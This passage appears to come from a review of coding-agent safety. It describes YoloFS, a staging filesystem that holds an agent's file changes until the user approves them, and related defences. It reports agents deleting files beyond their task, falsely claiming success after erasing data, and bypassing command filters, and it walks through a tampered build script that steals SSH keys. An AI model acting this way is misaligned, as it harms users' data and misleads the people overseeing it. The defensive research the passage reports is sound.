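A better sandbox boundary doesn't prevent harmful changes inside the sandbox. Codex and Cursor normally review a command only if it needs to leave the sandbox. The catalogue script in the postage example never needs to leave it, so the script would run without a prompt or a review. The developer would have to find the altered prices among the agent's changes.

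## YoloFS: letting the agent write and reviewing the changes

Permission limits can stop the catalogue script only if someone thinks of the right rule beforehand. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, present a different approach called YoloFS, which lets the agent write almost freely but puts its changes in a holding area. The real files stay as they were until the user accepts the changes. An agent that unexpectedly needs to edit another source file can therefore go ahead, whereas PORTICO's fixed narrow set would have blocked the edit.

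YoloFS is a filesystem, the part of an operating system through which programs read and write files. Its name refers to "YOLO mode", in which an agent runs without approval prompts.

### What a command doesn't reveal

The command `make` runs the build steps listed in a project's Makefile, and those steps can start scripts that start further scripts. A user who approves `make` approves the whole chain without seeing it. The model may have no more information than the user, since it normally gets back only the text the command printed. Zhong and colleagues call this the information gap. In one public report, an agent output "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

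They also describe a control gap, meaning that existing tools can't reliably prevent or undo file damage. A filter that blocks the delete command `rm` misses Python's `os.remove`, which also deletes files. Git can restore committed files, but not ignored files or files outside the repository, and an agent can delete the git history. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's rewind feature usually doesn't restore edits by sub-agents and doesn't track files changed by shell commands. So it would not repair the damage from a bad `make`.

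### The study of 290 reports

The diagnosis is based on 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most are GitHub issues, and 97 concern Claude Code. The researchers classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. The table covers the first two groups and leaves out cases where the answer was unknown.

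| | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| **Type of harm** | Unwanted writes 44%, deletions 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| **Location** | Inside the project 58%, outside it 42% |
| **Agent's reaction** | Carried on as normal 68%, apologised 21%, made false claims 11% |
| **User's awareness** | Noticed at once 83%, noticed later 10%, did not notice 8% |
| **Recovery** | Easy 31%, with substantial effort 29%, partly or wholly impossible 40% |

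Prompt injection played a part in only 21 of the 290 reports. Far more often, the model made a mistake, such as pursuing the wrong goal or deleting more than the user had asked. Policies that were too loose or too strict played a part in 130 reports. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project.

Public reports can't show how often such harm occurs, because nobody counts the sessions that went well. The 83% figure for users who noticed at once is probably too high, since people rarely report damage they haven't noticed.

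### Where the changes go

YoloFS covers the whole disk. When an agent's command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file into a separate store, and the command changes the copy. An internal map then points the file's path to the copy. For a deletion, the map marks the path as absent, and for a rename, it points the new path to the old contents without copying them. The agent sees the real files with its own changes applied, so it can edit `src/postage.py` and run pytest on the edited version before the user accepts any changes.

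YoloFS records each change in a journal. By default, it also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. The abandoned changes stay in the journal, so the user can still inspect them and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

At the end, the user reviews the net changes and then commits them to the real files, discards them or leaves them for later. The agent can't commit its own work. As Zhong and colleagues describe it, committing and discarding both apply to the whole session, so a user who wanted the postage repair without the new prices would first have to restore the old catalogue in the holding area.

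Undoing a change doesn't help if the agent has read a secret, so YoloFS controls access to sensitive files beforehand. Each path has one of five rules:

| Rule | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| `allow` | Permitted | Permitted |
| `write-ask` | Permitted | User decides |
| `read-only` | Permitted | Refused |
| `ask` | User decides | User decides |
| `deny` | Refused | Refused |

Permitted writes still go to the holding area. A folder's rule applies to everything in it unless a more specific rule overrides it. When the user has to decide, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the path, the operation and the program's name. The user can answer once or save a rule. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses the operation. Rules apply to a file whichever command is used, so an agent can't get around them by switching from `rm` to Python.

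Saved rules also apply in later sessions on the same project, so if a user allows access to a file for one repair, the agent can still access it during the next. PORTICO withdraws this kind of leftover permission.

### One build with an unwanted change

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the system with `cargo build`, the standard build command for Rust programs. The project depends on a package that an attacker has tampered with. The package's build script tries to read the user's SSH key, which gives access to other machines, and changes the user's shell configuration, a file that runs whenever a terminal opens.

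The agent runs the command without a prompt, and the compiled program goes to the holding area. When the script tries to open the SSH key, YoloFS pauses it, because the default rule for the user's home folder is `ask`. The user sees that the build is trying to read a private key and refuses.

The shell configuration file is normally in the home folder too, so the same rule should pause that write, although the paper doesn't mention a second prompt. If the user or an earlier rule allows the write, it changes only the staged copy, so the attacker's commands don't run when the user next opens an ordinary terminal.

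After the build, YoloFS shows the agent the refused read and the list of changed files. In the example, the list includes a shell configuration file, which a build should not change. The agent recognises the attack, returns to the snapshot from before the build and tries again with another package. Restoring the snapshot removes the compiled program along with the unwanted change, so the agent has to repeat the build.

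CapScope and PORTICO both leave this kind of transitive effect to a sandbox. YoloFS records it because the script has to go through the filesystem to change a file, no matter how many other programs run between the agent's command and the script.

### Eleven commands with hidden damage

To test whether agents notice such changes, the researchers built 11 small projects of 10 to 41 lines in which a routine command also damaged files. In one project, the build deleted source files. Some commands were readable scripts, others hid the damage behind a Makefile or a chain of scripts, and three were compiled programs without source code. The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the tasks with and without YoloFS, and did not tell it to look for damage.

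| Set-up | Agent undid the damage | Agent asked the user | Agent accepted or missed the damage | Command did not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

Codex's sandbox blocked every command at first, and Codex then asked to run each one outside the sandbox. Each request showed the command but not what it would do to the files, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

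For example, the agent using YoloFS noticed that a code style checker had deleted two files, and it undid the deletion. In the three tasks where the agent accepted the damage, the changes seemed to fit the job. A deployment script copied the source folder elsewhere and deleted the original, an installer reset the project's settings, and a program for fixing configuration files overwrote them with defaults.

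The real files were safe in all 11 tasks because nothing had been committed. The agent itself caught the damage in eight of them, and no person reviewed the other three. With so few tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for the agent's catch rate runs from 43% to 90%. YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results*, on the project's website, lists the damage as caught in all 11 tasks, which assumes that a user would have rejected the changes in the three unreviewed cases. Zhong and colleagues don't report how often the agent finished the requested job after undoing a command, so the result isn't a rate of clean completions.

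None of these tasks used planted instructions to mislead the agent, so they are probably easier than the postage example. There, an agent that believed the README would expect the catalogue to change and would have no reason to undo it, which would leave the user's review as the only check.

### Routine tasks, prompts and speed

A second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Some of the files were outside the project. An automated driver answered every permission request with "allow" and, where possible, "don't ask again".

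| Set-up | Success | User decisions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS didn't reduce success on these tasks, and it more than halved the number of decisions compared with Claude Code alone. It didn't prompt for access to files inside the project. However, the count leaves out the final review. Adding one review per task would bring YoloFS to 1.4 decisions per task, although in a real session one review would cover many operations. The comparison also predates Claude Code's default auto mode, which should have reduced its prompts. Because the driver never refused anything, the test can't show whether people would decide better when they see a path instead of a command.

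YoloFS is nearly as fast as Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem. Its performance when reading and writing a large file was within about 2% of Ext4's. In a longer test based on real changes to the Linux kernel, YoloFS matched Ext4 except for an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS, an existing Linux tool that can also hold changes in a separate layer, took 18% longer than YoloFS. These measurements don't include the time a person spends reading the changes.

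### Fewer refusals, with some exceptions

Holding changes back removes one cause of failed repairs. CapScope's preflight has to predict which source file needs the edit. That prediction is unnecessary with YoloFS and a rule that allows writes in the project.

Some refusals would remain. YoloFS grants no access beyond what the user already has, so an agent without administrator rights still couldn't install a program in `/usr/local/bin`, as two of the Boundary-Bench tasks require. An agent working overnight would also be refused any file under the `ask` rule, because the request would time out.

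### Effects that leave the filesystem

Staging applies only to files. If an agent sends a password over the network, discarding the session's changes doesn't undo the leak. The `ask` rule on the home folder helps protect an SSH key, but many projects keep passwords in an `.env` file inside the project. Unless the user sets a stricter rule for that file, an agent could read and upload it before the review. Zhong and colleagues leave network traffic and other non-file effects to separate defences, so YoloFS would need to be combined with an egress limit. A database server already running outside YoloFS would also write to its real files, and YoloFS couldn't undo those writes.

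*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to outgoing actions. The system holds messages and network requests in an outbox, checks them together with the file changes, and sends them only if the whole task passes. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable alone, and the leak becomes visible only when the system traces the message back to the logs. Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in its test before any harmful effect occurred, compared with 14 for methods adapted from existing defences.

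After Cordon releases a message, it can only record the message or try to compensate for it. *Atomix* (2026) also delays irreversible actions until the end, because restoring an agent's earlier state does not undo "an email, booking, or remote API update". Delay works well for messages, but a coding agent that downloads a package usually needs the server's reply before it can continue.

### Whether the reviewer notices

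The rest of the protection depends on the review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the visible checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that alertness fades quickly, which is a problem for reviewing an agent's changes because most reviews will contain nothing harmful.

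These were errors inside the requested code, which are harder to spot than an unrelated file in a list. A user who asked for a postage repair and sees the price catalogue among the changed files has reason to look closer. If the planted change were in `src/postage.py`, next to the repair, the user couldn't tell from the list that anything was wrong.

Staging would have recorded every planted action in CapScope's test, so we can use that test to estimate roughly how good the review would have to be. A reviewer would have had to find and remove roughly 84% to 92% of the side effects in the repaired projects, without losing the repairs, for the runs under ambient authority to match CapScope's clean completions.

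Developers may be better at reviewing changes than at approving commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Staging replaces some of those approvals with a review of changes, which these developers already do carefully. But 55% of respondents found large or multi-file changes hard to review. A build can alter thousands of files, and an unwanted edit to one of them is easy to miss unless the tool separates build output from the files that people maintain.
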